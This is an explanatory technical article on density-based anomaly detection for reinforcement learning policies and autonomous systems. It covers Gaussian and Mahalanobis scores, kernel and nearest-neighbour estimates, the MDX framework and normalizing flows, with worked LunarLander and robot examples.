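# Density estimation for anomaly detection in reinforcement learning and autonomous systems

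## Unfamiliar states and scoring them by density

Anomaly detection is the task of finding observations that deviate considerably from what is normal. Banks use it to find fraudulent payments, and factories use it to find failing machines. One family of methods estimates a probability density, a function that is high where normal data are common and low where they are rare, and treats new observations of low density as suspect. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. Density methods can monitor such a program after training, or the learned controller of a robot or self-driving car, to raise an alarm when it meets conditions that its training did not cover.

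### A lander and its policy

LunarLander, a small and widely used simulator in which a spacecraft has to land on a pad, contains all the parts of the problem. The Farama Foundation's *Lunar Lander*, the simulator's documentation page, gives the state as eight numbers: horizontal and vertical position, horizontal and vertical velocity, tilt angle, rotation speed, and two flags that show whether each leg is touching the ground. At each time step, the craft can do nothing or fire its left, main or right engine. It starts at the top of the screen with a random push. It earns points for approaching the pad and slowing down, loses a little for each engine burn, and gains 100 points for a safe landing or loses 100 for a crash. A total of 200 points counts as a solution.

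A policy is the learned rule that maps observations to actions. Here it is a neural network that takes in the eight numbers and picks an engine. A transition consists of a state *s*, the action *a* taken in it and the state *s′* that follows. A rollout, or episode, is one recorded run from start to end. In *OOD-RL-Bench*, a test suite for anomaly detectors, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) trained a LunarLander policy for 210,000 steps, after which it averaged about 230 points.

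### Why failure can be silent

Such a network returns an action for any eight numbers, including combinations that never occurred in training, and its output may not show which inputs are unfamiliar. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023) measured how much worse a policy can perform on unfamiliar inputs. Their LunarLander policy averaged 222 points in normal flights. When they added random noise to its readings from some point in the flight onward, the average fell to −129. When they instead set some of the readings to zero, the average was 30.

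Concern about unfamiliar inputs predates deep reinforcement learning. In 1994, Christopher Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* identified novel input data as an important potential source of error for neural networks in industrial use and proposed a quantitative measure of novelty. The problem remains for robot policies built on internet-pretrained models. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026), it is especially unclear how a new situation relates to the ones these policies handle reliably, so they may fail abruptly.

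A policy also differs from, say, an image classifier in that its actions affect its next input. If the lander fires the wrong side engine, it tilts more than it should, and the policy has to choose its next action from that state. This breaks the assumption, made by most statistical learning methods, that inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound on the resulting errors for policies that imitate an expert. A policy that errs with probability ε on the states the expert visits can make as many as T²ε errors, in expectation, over T steps, because one error can lead to states that the expert never showed. With ε = 0.001 and a flight of 500 steps, the bound is 250 errors, compared with an average of 0.5 if errors did not affect later inputs.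 The bound is a worst case, but in some problems the number of errors does grow with the square of the number of steps.

Müller, Illium and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Anomaly Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that sequential decision-making makes anomaly detection a different task in reinforcement learning. In their example, a robot drives into a shelf because someone has moved it. Products fall off, block the way and damage the robot, so the robot's own actions turn one small change into many anomalies. They also argue that most earlier work did not address this task. Researchers had added noise to game images, turned them upside down or mixed in frames from another game, and an ordinary vision model could probably detect such changes without considering actions. Müller and colleagues call instead for anomalies that belong to the environment, such as road workers who appear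 only occasionally, and for conditions that drift over time.

They formalize the task using a hidden context that determines which states can occur and how one leads to the next. The detector has to decide whether the current context is familiar, ideally using a density p with p(c) > p(c′) for every normal context c and every anomalous context c′. Wind in LunarLander is an example of a hidden setting. It is off by default, and the eight state variables do not include it, so a detector can infer wind only from how the craft moves.

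### What counts as an anomaly

*A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines anomalies as the points x with p(x) ≤ τ, where p is the density of normal data and the threshold τ is so low that normal data seldom fall under it. Some writers reserve "anomaly" for a point from a different process, "outlier" for a rare point from the normal process and "novelty" for a point from a new region of a normal process that is changing. If cats are the normal class, a dog is an anomaly, a cat of a rare breed is an outlier and a cat of a new breed is a novelty. The review drops the distinction because the methods for finding all three are essentially the same.

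An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data of the policy or detector. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat anomaly detection, OOD detection and three related problems in a single framework. The finer distinctions between these problems depend largely on class labels, which reinforcement learning lacks. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, observe that the reinforcement learning literature often uses "anomaly detection" and "OOD detection" interchangeably. The two terms can still apply to different cases. For example, a fault may delay a sensor reading by five steps, yet the reported state may be ordinary and have high density.

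Safety engineers also have to consider the operating domain, which is the set of conditions under which the maker claims the system is safe. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) illustrates this with traffic signs. A Chinese sign lies outside the operating domain of a car developed for Europe, while a rare European sign lies inside it but can still be OOD for the car's sign detector if few training images contained it. A density model, which assigns each input a density learned from normal data, may give both signs a low value, so the value doesn't show whether the car has left its operating domain or only met a sign that was rare in the training data.

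Nasvytis and colleagues divide anomalies in reinforcement learning into sensory anomalies, which change the observations but not the environment's dynamics, and semantic anomalies, which change the dynamics. A noisy sensor on the lander is a sensory anomaly because the readings jitter around the true values while the physics stays the same. A stuck engine is a semantic anomaly. When the policy commands the left engine, the main engine fires again, and accurate readings show a motion that does not match the command. In Mittag and colleagues' version of this fault, the only action the detector receives is the commanded one, as in a real system whose logs do not show the fault.

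The division is by cause, but the effects soon overlap, because a policy that acts on noisy readings will steer the craft into states that really are strange. Faults also tend to persist. Nasvytis and colleagues give the example of a smudge on a camera lens, which produces a long series of similar errors instead of independent random ones.

An unfamiliar state is not necessarily dangerous. When Haider and colleagues changed masses and actions by 1 percent and applied weak forces in four simulated control tasks, the average reward changed by no more than 1 percent. In LunarLander, sensor noise that grew slowly over time reduced their policy's score of 222 by only about 30 points. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) similarly notes that robots trained by imitation can often handle brief or mild OOD situations. Its monitor therefore looks for several OOD observations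 in a row, together with high uncertainty about the robot's next actions.

Müller and colleagues prefer a policy that copes with novelty, paired with a detector that still reports it, to a policy that learns to ignore whatever does not matter for its task. A car whose only goal is to travel along the highway might ignore signs of a forest fire beside the road, even though its operator would want to know about them. Deciding how much novelty deserves a report requires domain knowledge, because the density p describes how common a state is, not what its consequences are.

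### The recipe

The basic method records rollouts of the trained policy under normal conditions and fits a density p to the recorded data. For LunarLander, Mittag and colleagues used thirty rollouts of at most 500 steps each. In operation, the detector computes an anomaly score for each new input x, usually −log p(x), so that a high score means a low density. It raises an alarm whenever the score exceeds a threshold chosen with the help of normal data.

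Suppose the score depends only on the lander's tilt, which in normal flight follows a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1 radians. An upright lander then scores about −1.4, and one tilted by 0.3 radians scores about 3.1. Scores can be negative because a density can be larger than 1, but only their order matters for the ranking. A threshold of 0.54 corresponds to a tilt of 0.196 radians in either direction, and 5 percent of normal readings lie beyond it.

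All of this assumes that the recordings contain only normal behaviour. If an engine was already wearing out during the recorded rollouts, the model learns to treat its behaviour as normal. Ruff and colleagues call this contamination, and the more of it there is, the more it distorts the boundary.

### What the density can be fitted to

The input x can be several things, and the choice determines which faults can affect the score.

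With single states, p covers the eight readings at one moment. Strong noise or a reading stuck at zero will push the state out of the usual region. A fault that leaves the overall distribution of states unchanged will go undetected, and so will the late reading described above. The stuck engine is a less obvious case because no single reading is wrong, but the craft soon drifts into unusual positions, which a density over states can detect without access to the cause.

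Raw images are often too large and too full of irrelevant detail, so designers use network features, the internal activations that the policy computes from an observation. *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) fits a Gaussian distribution for each action in Atari games and measures how far a new observation lies from it. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* supports working in the policy's own feature space because anomalies there are more indicative of failure than anomalies in raw observations. However, the policy may have learned to discard something important. If the highway car's features contain no trace of the smoke, the smoke will not affect any density over them. Designers may also be unable to use features because a robot manufacturer refuses access to the inside of its network.

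A density over transitions, usually in the form p(s′ | s, a), measures how plausible the next state is given the current state and action. It suits the stuck engine because a left-engine command followed by the motion of a main-engine burn is improbable, even if both states are ordinary. But it can miss an agent that has moved into unfamiliar states where each step remains predictable, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) point out in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*. An example would be a lander far off to one side, falling normally under gravity.

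Finally, p can be a density over a short window of consecutive steps. Ruff and colleagues distinguish points that are anomalous by themselves, points that are anomalous only in context, and sequences that are anomalous even though every point in them is normal. For example, a craft near the top of the screen is normal at step 5 but odd at step 400, and readings in a shuffled order may each be normal even though the sequence is not. Windows can expose such patterns, as well as slow drift, but a window of twenty steps with eight readings each already contains 160 numbers, and a fault has to fill part of the window before it can be detected.

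### True alarms, false alarms and AUROC

For example, four time steps from a normal flight might score 1, 2, 3 and 6, and four from a flight with a stuck engine might score 4, 5, 7 and 9. A threshold of 4.5 flags three of the four faulty steps, so the true-positive rate, the share of anomalous inputs flagged, is 0.75. It also flags one normal step, so the false-positive rate, the share of normal inputs flagged, is 0.25. Raising the threshold to 6.5 removes the false alarm but misses half of the faulty steps.

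AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores separate anomalous from normal inputs without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it equals the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one. The example has sixteen pairs of one faulty and one normal step, and the faulty step scores higher in fourteen of them, so the AUROC is 0.875. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

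Values below 0.5 are also possible. On CartPole, where the policy balances a pole on a cart, Haider and colleagues found that a simple Gaussian density reached only 0.27 under minor disturbances. The density score measures how rare a state is in the normal data, not whether it is faulty. The pole spends most of each episode in a stable position, so the short settling phase at the start is rare and received higher anomaly scores than the disturbed steps that came later.

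AUROC also doesn't measure how many false alarms an operator would get or how quickly a detector would flag an anomaly. A false-positive rate of 0.05 per step means about 25 false alarms in a normal flight of 500 steps, and a detector that ranks inputs well can still cross its threshold late.

### Detectors without a density

Some detectors don't use p. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately to make the same prediction, such as the next state, and their disagreement can serve as the anomaly score. This needs no failure data either. Haider and colleagues found that it consistently performed worse than scores based on prediction error. They suspect that the networks often make similar, overconfident mistakes on anomalous states.

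Another option is to train a classifier on labelled examples of normal operation and failure. Hodge and colleagues report that supervised detectors tend to outperform other kinds, provided that the labelled data are complete and accurate. That condition is hard to meet because, as Müller and colleagues note, normal data are cheap, but anomalous data are scarce, expensive and in most cases impossible to obtain. Even a large collection of failures would not solve the problem, because anything that is not normal is an anomaly, and a classifier trained on stuck engines will not necessarily detect a new kind of sensor fault. A density model needs only recordings of the policy operating normally.

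Ruff and colleagues say density estimation generally needs more samples than other approaches, because fitting the full density amounts to estimating the boundary for every possible threshold at once. Methods that draw a single boundary around the normal data need fewer samples. However, a density ranks all inputs, so an operator who finds the alarms too frequent can move the threshold without refitting the model.

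## Gaussian and kernel density estimates

The tilt example assumed a bell-shaped (Gaussian) density, which needs only a centre and a width. A Gaussian over several readings also describes how the readings vary together, so it can give a low density to an unusual combination of values that are each ordinary. A single Gaussian fits badly if the normal data form several clusters or a curved shape. Mixtures of Gaussians, kernel density estimates and nearest-neighbour distances can follow such shapes, but they need more data or computation.

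### The Gaussian and the Mahalanobis distance

Let x be a vector of d numbers, such as the lander's eight readings. Fitting a Gaussian to n recorded vectors means computing their mean μ and their d × d covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each reading, the square of its standard deviation. The entry for two different readings is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive if the readings tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises.

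The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input is

D²(x) = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

For a single reading, D is the number of standard deviations between the reading and the mean. For several readings, Σ⁻¹ scales the deviation in each direction according to how much normal data vary in that direction, so a deviation of a given size adds more to D where normal data vary less.

Suppose a vehicle has two speed sensors on the same axle. After rescaling, each has mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. One pair of readings is (2, 2) and another is (2, −2). A check on each sensor separately cannot tell these apart, because every reading is two standard deviations from its mean. The squared Mahalanobis distance for this covariance matrix is

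D² = (x₁² − 1.8 x₁x₂ + x₂²) / 0.19.

The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0.8 / 0.19, or about 4.2, for (2, 2), where both sensors show that the vehicle is fast. It is 15.2 / 0.19 = 80 for (2, −2), where the sensors contradict each other, which almost never happens in the normal data.

If the data are Gaussian, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, so a cut-off can come from a standard table. For two readings, 99 percent of normal pairs have a D² below 9.2. About 12 percent of normal pairs lie farther out than (2, 2), which is well inside this limit, while (2, −2) is far beyond it.

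Mahalanobis distance and Gaussian density give the same ranking, since

−log p(x) = ½ D²(x) + ½ log det Σ + (d/2) log 2π,

and only the first term depends on x. In the example the other two terms add up to about 1.0, so the negative log densities are 3.1 and 41. A detector that uses D² therefore has the same AUROC as one that uses −log p. The constant terms matter only when a detector compares several Gaussians, because a wide Gaussian has a lower peak than a narrow one.

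Mittag and colleagues' version of the detector can add a ridge term λI to covariance matrices that are hard to invert reliably, which increases every variance on the diagonal by a small number λ. With λ = 0.1, the squared distance of (2, 2) barely changes, from 4.2 to 4.0, but that of (2, −2) drops from 80 to 40. The ridge makes the calculation more stable, but it has the largest effect in the directions in which normal data vary least, so the detector becomes somewhat less sensitive to points like (2, −2) that break the usual relationship between the variables.

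### When normal data form clusters

A robot crosses a hall with a pillar in the middle. It passes the pillar on the left and right equally often, at a distance of about 3 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres on each side. Its sideways position x, measured in metres from the pillar, therefore has two clusters, centred at −3 and +3.

The mean of these data is 0 and their variance is 9.25, almost all of it from the gap between the clusters. A single Gaussian with this mean and variance peaks at 0, where the robot would hit the pillar. The squared Mahalanobis distance is 0 there and about 0.97 at the centre of either cluster, so the detector ranks the collision as more normal than the usual route. More recordings would not help, because the estimates of the mean and variance are already correct and the error comes from assuming a single Gaussian.

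A Gaussian mixture adds several Gaussians together:

p(x) = π₁ N(x; μ₁, Σ₁) + … + π_m N(x; μ_m, Σ_m),

where N is a Gaussian density and the weights π add up to 1. With one component on each side of the pillar, the density at 0 is about 33 million times lower than at a cluster centre. The usual fitting method, expectation–maximization, alternates between two calculations. It works out how probable it is that each component produced each data point, and then uses those probabilities as weights to update the means, covariances and component weights. It repeats this until the fit stops improving.

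The designer must choose the number of components, m. If m is too small, one component can still span a gap in the data. If m is too large, a component can shrink onto a single training point, where its density grows without limit. Adding a ridge term to each covariance matrix prevents this. Mixtures also need more data than a single Gaussian because each component has its own parameters to estimate, which for eight readings are 8 means and 36 distinct variances and covariances.

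### Kernel density estimates

A kernel density estimate (KDE) avoids the choice of m by placing a small bump, the kernel K, on every training point and averaging the bumps. In d dimensions the formula is

p̂(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h).

Here xᵢ is the i-th training point and h, the bandwidth, sets the width of the bumps. K is often a standard Gaussian, and dividing by hᵈ keeps the total probability at 1. A single h for all readings works only if they are on comparable scales, so designers usually rescale each reading first. Without rescaling, a bandwidth that suits a position in metres may be far too wide for an angle in radians.

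For the robot, with h = 0.5 and many training points, the bumps increase each cluster's variance from 0.25 to 0.5. The estimated density at 0 is then about 4,000 times lower than at a cluster centre, so the KDE ranks the two positions correctly. Under the true density the ratio is about 33 million, but the bumps fill in part of the gap between the clusters.

Mittag and colleagues score each input by −log(p̂(x) + ε). The small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite where the estimated density is near zero, but it also caps the score. If ε were 10⁻¹², the maximum score would be about 27.6, and two inputs very far from the data would score almost the same even if one was ten times farther away. The cap doesn't affect an alarm with a threshold below it, but it makes extreme faults hard for an operator to rank by severity.

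#### Choosing the bandwidth

Too large a bandwidth can undo the kernel density estimate's advantage over a single Gaussian. At h = 2, the estimated density at a cluster centre is only about 1.5 times the density at the pillar. At h = 3, the two clusters merge, and the density at the pillar is about 8 percent higher than on the usual route. Too small a bandwidth causes false alarms between the recorded positions. At h = 0.01, a normal position 0.05 metres from its nearest training point gets less than four millionths of the density at the peak of that point's bump.

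A common rule of thumb for one-dimensional data is h = 1.06 σ n^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation of all the data. It works well if the data are roughly Gaussian, but it smooths the robot's positions too much. For 1,000 positions it gives h = 0.81, because σ includes the distance between the clusters. The ratio of the estimated density at a cluster centre to that at the pillar then falls from about 4,000 to about 70, although the ranking is still correct.

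Cross-validation can choose the bandwidth of a kernel density estimate (KDE) without assuming a shape for the distribution. It fits the KDE to part of the normal data with several candidate bandwidths and keeps the one that gives the highest average log density to the rest. When the data come from running a policy, the held-out part should consist of complete rollouts, because consecutive time steps are often almost identical. If individual steps are split at random, nearly every held-out state has a close copy in the training data, so cross-validation favors a very small bandwidth. The KDE then gives low density to normal states in new rollouts.

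### Nearest-neighbour distance

A KDE fixes the size of the neighbourhood and measures how much data it contains. Nearest-neighbour methods fix the number of data points, k, and measure how far the neighbourhood has to extend to contain them. If r is the distance from x to its k-th nearest training point, a local estimate of the density is

p̂(x) = k / (n V rᵈ),

where V is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For 1,000 training points on a line and k = 10, a radius of 0.1 gives a density of 0.05, and a radius of 1 gives 0.005. The negative logarithm of this estimate equals d log r plus a constant, so ranking inputs by distance to the k-th neighbour is the same as ranking them by estimated density. Many programs therefore use r itself as the anomaly score.

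In k-nearest-neighbour methods, the neighbourhood shrinks where data are dense and grows where they are sparse. There is no bandwidth to set, but choosing k raises similar problems. With k = 1, a single faulty reading in the training data makes everything close to it look normal. With k = 50, a rare but legitimate manoeuvre that contributed only 20 training points looks anomalous, because most of its 50 nearest neighbours belong to other parts of the flight. *Bagged Regularized k-Distances for Anomaly Detection* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports that distance-based methods are among the best performers when no labelled anomalies are available, but that they are highly sensitive to the choice of k. A designer who has only normal rollouts cannot tune k on labelled examples, which is the usual remedy.

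### What breaks

All local methods need training data near each normal input, which is harder to get as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose data fill a cube evenly and a neighbourhood must contain 1 percent of them. In two dimensions, the neighbourhood's sides need to be only a tenth as long as the cube's. In eight dimensions, the number of readings from the lander, they have to be 56 percent as long. For a window of twenty steps, which has 160 numbers, they have to be 97 percent as long, so the neighbourhood isn't local in any useful sense. Real data usually occupy only a small part of the space, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

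A Gaussian works better than a kernel density estimate in high dimensions because it doesn't need neighbouring data points, but the size of its covariance matrix grows with the square of the dimension. Eight readings require 36 variances and covariances, while a layer of 512 network features requires 131,328. Maciejewski and co-authors, writing about image and text classifiers, say Gaussian models are popular because they are simple, but caution that the resulting Mahalanobis scores still rely on estimating a density in high-dimensional data.

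The covariance matrix has no inverse if there are fewer training points than dimensions, or if a reading never changes. Suppose a designer cuts the lander's recordings just before touchdown, so that both leg-contact flags are always 0. Their variance is then zero, and the matrix can be inverted only because of the ridge term. With λ = 10⁻⁶, the first leg to touch the ground adds a million to the squared distance, and every landing sets off the alarm. With λ = 1, it adds only 1, and the detector hardly reacts to a flag that wrongly shows contact at high altitude. The training data contain no information about which value of λ is right.

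Anomalies in the training data affect Gaussian and kernel density estimates differently. Suppose 90 percent of a sensor's readings come from normal operation, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other 10 percent come from a fault that produced readings of 5. Under the normal data alone, a reading of 5 is five standard deviations from the mean. The faulty readings shift the estimated mean to 0.5 and widen the standard deviation to about 1.8, so the same reading is now only 2.5 standard deviations away and passes a 99 percent test. Statisticians call this masking. In a KDE, the faulty readings form a separate peak at 5, so the detector misses the same fault if it recurs. The density elsewhere is almost unchanged, so the detector can still flag a reading of −5, which is 3.1 standard deviations from the mean under the widened Gaussian.

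The methods also differ in how much computation they need. A Gaussian replaces the training data with μ and Σ, so scoring an input takes about d² multiplications, or some 260,000 for 512 features, regardless of how much data was recorded. A plain KDE or nearest-neighbour search compares each new input with every stored point. This is trivial for thirty lander rollouts, which contain at most 15,000 points of eight numbers each. For a million stored vectors of 512 features, it takes 512 million subtractions per time step, or about 10 billion per second for a controller running at 20 steps per second. Search trees can skip most of the comparisons when there are few dimensions, but they lose much of this advantage when there are many. Designers can also keep only a sample of the training points, but this risks dropping the rare normal ones.

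### One Gaussian per action: MDX

The 2021 framework that fitted one Gaussian per action in Atari games later became MDX. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) extended the tests to classical control tasks and driving scenarios in the published version, *A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The method comes from image classification, where Lee and colleagues (2018) fitted a Gaussian to the network features of each class, and MDX adapts it by using the policy's actions as the classes.

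The method groups states by the action the policy chose, then computes the mean and covariance of the policy network's features in each group. A new state is suspicious if its features are far from all the groups in Mahalanobis distance. This resembles a Gaussian mixture, but the actions already assign each point to a component, so fitting it doesn't require expectation–maximization. Grouping by action makes sense because a policy network has to separate states that call for different actions, and a single Gaussian over all the states could peak in the empty space between groups.

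Zhang and colleagues treat detection as a statistical hypothesis test. The test assumes that a state is normal and rejects this hypothesis if Gaussian features would produce such a large distance only with some small probability. With ten features, the squared distance to the correct Gaussian exceeds 18.3 for only 5 percent of normal states. The designer can therefore set a threshold without any examples of anomalies. However, the threshold depends on the features being Gaussian, and many networks set all negative features to zero, which leaves a spike at zero that no Gaussian has. The actual false-alarm rate can then be quite different from the nominal 5 percent. MDX therefore also has a distribution-free version, which uses conformal inference to compare scores with those from normal data instead of using the chi-squared table.

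A third version deals with masking by using a robust Mahalanobis distance, in which outliers in the training data have little influence on the mean and covariance. The minimum covariance determinant, a standard method for computing this distance, finds the subset of the data, often between half and three quarters, that forms the tightest cloud, and estimates the Gaussian mainly from that subset. In the example with faulty readings at 5, this would recover a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. But the method cannot distinguish faults outside the cloud from rare normal states, such as CartPole's settling phase, so those states could cause false alarms.

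Zhang and colleagues tested the framework on three kinds of outlier, both offline and online. Random outliers are observations with added noise. Adversarial outliers are observations that an attacker has altered to mislead the policy, often too slightly for a person to notice. Out-of-distribution (OOD) outliers include frames from another game. They report that the method was effective across the three groups of environments.

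Adversarial attacks are a good reason to use features instead of pixels for density estimation. An attacked image can be almost identical to a normal one, so a density over images has little to detect. But the attack has to change the features to change the policy's action, and this can move them away from every action's group. An attacker who knows about this defence could evade it by moving the features to the centre of another action's group, which would change the action and still produce a small distance.

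MDX dates from a time when researchers mostly tested detectors on altered observations. Müller and colleagues criticized this practice because a detector can pass such tests without considering actions. MDX uses actions only to group states. It scores each state separately and doesn't check whether the action led to a plausible next state. Later work moved towards anomalies that unfold over time, and Nasvytis and colleagues report that their time-series detector, DEXTER, outperformed existing detectors on benchmarks that include such anomalies.

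### Later tests of Gaussian and kernel detectors

Action groups are available only if the policy chooses from a short list of actions. The controller in *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems* (Saxena and Scheinker, 2026) instead sets the strengths of 22 magnets in a simulated particle accelerator on a continuous scale. Its observation is a beam profile, which gives the beam's width and how fast that width changes, horizontally and vertically, at 4,000 places along the beamline. These 16,000 numbers are far too many for a covariance matrix.

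Saxena and Scheinker first trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each profile to a code of three numbers and reconstructs the profile from it. They used 680,000 simulated profiles, all produced by small random changes to an expert-tuned magnet setting. Training pushes the codes towards a Gaussian with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlations. For that Gaussian, the squared Mahalanobis distance is the sum of the squares of the three numbers. If this distance exceeds a threshold, control passes from the learned policy to extremum seeking, a slower method that adjusts the magnets by small trial changes and needs no model of the accelerator.

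In the test, one magnet moved by up to a metre along the beamline, though all magnets had stayed in place during the policy's training. The beam became uneven and swung out towards the wall of the pipe. The codes of 128 profiles from this drift formed a path leading out of the cloud of codes from 8,192 normal profiles, even though the network received only the beam profile, not the magnet's position. Saxena and Scheinker give typical Mahalanobis values of 2 to 4 in the central normal region and 5 to 6 at the far end of the drift.

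The strength of this separation depends on whether those values are squared. Fewer than 2 in 100,000 draws from the assumed Gaussian would reach 5 if the values are plain distances, but about one in six would if they are squared distances, as in the switching rule. With squared distances, a threshold of 5 would take control away from a healthy policy far too often. Saxena and Scheinker propose choosing the threshold from the distances of training profiles, which is sensible because real codes need not follow the assumed Gaussian exactly. Their evidence is a picture of the codes for one type of drift, which is weaker than a measured rate of missed faults and false alarms.

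Mittag and colleagues measured how well a Mahalanobis detector and a KDE detect faults in LunarLander. The Mahalanobis detector used recorded states or transitions rather than policy features, so the results are better evidence about the Gaussian assumption than about MDX. Both methods almost perfectly detected a sudden shift of all readings to a new range, with AUROCs of 0.981 for the Mahalanobis detector and 0.997 for the KDE. For the stuck engine, the AUROCs were 0.889 and 0.919. The KDE also did better on average over all nine faults, likely in part because lander data are far from Gaussian. For example, a leg flag is always 0 or 1, but a fitted Gaussian peaks at the mean of the flag's readings, a value between 0 and 1 that the sensor never reports.

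Mittag and colleagues shuffled some of the readings over time, so that each kept its usual range of values but no longer matched the others, much like the contradictory speed sensors. A detector based on statistics from short windows came first, ahead of the Mahalanobis detector, with an AUROC of 0.999. This is the most surprising result, because the Mahalanobis distance seems well suited to such a fault. They conclude that it works less well for non-Gaussian disturbances and broken correlations of this kind.

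The two-sensor example suggests one possible cause. The pair (1, −1) has a squared distance of 20 when the correlation is 0.9, which is clearly anomalous, but only 2.9 when the correlation is 0.3, which is well inside the 99 percent limit. A covariance matrix averages the relationship between two readings over the whole flight, and readings that are closely linked during the descent may have no fixed relation once the craft is on the ground. Shuffling also makes readings jump from one step to the next, which a density over single states cannot detect.

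## Normalizing flows

A normalizing flow is an invertible neural network that maps data to Gaussian noise. The density of the noise is easy to compute, and the density of the data follows from it after correcting for how much the network stretches or compresses space. Like a kernel density estimate, a flow can fit curved distributions, but it doesn't have to store the training data or compare new inputs with them. Its main weakness is that it models data with separate clusters poorly.

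### Change of variables

The lander's tilt has a standard deviation of 0.1 radians in normal flight. The function f(x) = x / 0.1 turns the tilt into a code z with a standard deviation of 1. A range of tilts 0.01 radians wide becomes a range of codes 0.1 wide. Both ranges contain the same probability, so the density over tilts is ten times the density over codes. A standard Gaussian has a density of 0.4 at zero, so an upright lander has a density of 4.0 and a score of −log 4.0, or about −1.4, the same as before.

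With several variables, the formula is

p(x) = p_Z(f(x)) · |det J(x)|,

where p_Z is the standard Gaussian density and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of the partial derivatives ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ. The absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which f changes the volume of a small region around x. In logarithms, the product becomes a sum:

log p(x) = log p_Z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

Training adjusts f to maximize the average log p(x) of the normal data. With only the first term, the network could map every input to zero, where the Gaussian peaks. The determinant term prevents this, because squeezing all inputs together brings the determinant close to zero and makes its logarithm very negative.

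An ordinary network may have no inverse, and computing its Jacobian determinant takes time that grows with the cube of the number of variables. Flows therefore use special layers that are easy to invert and have a simple Jacobian determinant.

### Affine coupling layers

The most common such layer, the affine coupling layer, works in four steps:

1. Split the input x into two parts, x_A and x_B.
2. Feed x_A into an ordinary neural network, which predicts a log scale s and a shift t for each number in x_B.
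3. Compute z_B = x_B · exp(s) + t for each of these numbers, and keep z_A = x_A.
4. Add up all the values of s. The sum is the layer's log determinant.

The Jacobian is triangular because z_A does not depend on x_B, and each number in z_B depends on only one number in x_B. Its determinant is therefore the product of the scales exp(s), and its log determinant is the sum of the numbers in s. The layer is also easy to invert because x_A is unchanged, so the same network can predict s and t again, and x_B = (z_B − t) · exp(−s). This does not require inverting the network, so the network can be as complex as the designer likes. A flow stacks several coupling layers with different splits so that every variable changes, and adds up their log determinants.

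Suppose x₁ is the lander's tilt and x₂ its rotation speed, both rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1. The policy corrects tilt, so a craft that leans to one side usually rotates back towards the other. A trained layer might be

z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₂ + 0.8 x₁) / 0.6.

The scale is 1/0.6, so the log determinant is 0.51 everywhere. The point (1, −0.8), a tilted lander rotating back, has the code (1, 0). Its Gaussian log density is −2.34, and adding 0.51 gives −1.83. The point (1, 0.8), a lander with the same tilt that is rotating further over, has the code (1, 2.67). Its log density is −5.89 + 0.51 = −5.38, so its density is about 35 times lower than that of the first point.

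This layer describes a Gaussian with a correlation of −0.8, so the Mahalanobis distance would rank the two points the same way. A flow is more useful when the relationship is curved. Suppose x₁ is a standard Gaussian and x₂ equals x₁² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. A layer with z₂ = (x₂ − x₁²) / 0.1 gives a log density of about 0 at the normal point (1, 1) and −49.5 at (0, 1). A single Gaussian fitted to these data would peak at their mean, (0, 1), even though normal data almost never come near it.

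### Autoregressive and continuous flows

An autoregressive flow transforms each variable using all the variables before it: zᵢ = (xᵢ − mᵢ) / σᵢ, where a network computes mᵢ and σᵢ from x₁ to xᵢ₋₁. The log determinant is minus the sum of the log σᵢ. A suitable network can compute every mᵢ and σᵢ in one pass, so scoring is fast. Generating new data is slow because the flow has to produce the variables one after another, but a detector doesn't need to generate data.

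A continuous flow replaces the stack of layers with gradual motion. A network defines a velocity field v(x, t), which gives the speed and direction of a point at position x and time t. Points start as noise at t = 0 and follow the field until they are distributed like the data at t = 1. To score an input x, a numerical solver starts from it at t = 1 and follows the field backwards to a noise vector x₀. The log density is

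log p(x) = log p_Z(x₀) − ∫₀¹ ∇·v(x_t, t) dt,

where x_t is the position at time t. The divergence ∇·v is the sum of the derivatives ∂vᵢ/∂xᵢ. It is positive where the field spreads points apart, which lowers the density. For the tilt, the field v = −2.3x shrinks the noise to a standard deviation of 0.1. Its divergence is −2.3, so the formula adds 2.3, which is log 10, the same correction as before.

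Early continuous flows had to run an ODE solver throughout training. Flow matching avoids this by training the velocity field directly. Each training step draws a noise vector x₀, a data point x₁ and a time t, and computes the point (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁ on the straight line between them. The network is trained to predict the direction x₁ − x₀ at that point. Lines from different pairs cross, so the network learns an average of their directions, and following this average still turns the noise distribution into the data distribution.

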